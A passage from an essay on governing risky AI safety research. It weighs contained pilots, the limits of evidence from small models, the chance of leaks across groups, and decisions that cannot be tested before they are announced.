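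A test of whether detectors still work after a new training method could resemble the first row. Researchers could use a small model on a secure computer, delete it afterwards, and tell only a few people. A pilot meant to show whether a paper would speed up a race between companies would look more like the last row, because a test inside one laboratory can't show how its rivals would react.

Results from small models can also be misleading. Christiano expected debate to start working on language models about a hundred times smaller than it turned out to need. A pilot might therefore fail because its model is too small rather than because the idea is wrong, and a pilot that does no harm may be weak evidence about a much larger system.

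Different rules could then apply to the pilot and to what follows. If one supporter among five groups is enough to start a contained pilot, someone will pilot a harmful project worth −1 about 58% of the time. If the pilot has 5% of the full project's effects, the expected loss is about 0.03, compared with 0.58 for the full project. The five groups could then vote on whether to publish or use the method, with better evidence than before. This lets a dissenter try to show that the majority is wrong without deciding for everyone.

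Research is harder to contain if every group runs its own pilot. If each of five groups has a 10% chance of leaking its work, the chance of at least one leak is 41%. It would be safer for one group to run the pilot for all of them, with a critic helping to design it and reading the results. The critic could also insist on agreeing beforehand which results would end the project. By the time a pilot looks promising, the team will have hired people, raised money and grown attached to its idea, so a step that everyone called reversible may be hard to reverse.

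Some ideas cannot be tried on a small scale first, because the harm comes from showing that something is possible, as EleutherAI argued about GPT-3. A group can keep such a result private for a while, but it cannot test the effect of announcing it without making the announcement. The people deciding whether to announce it must therefore choose before they have that evidence, and can only compare their reasons.
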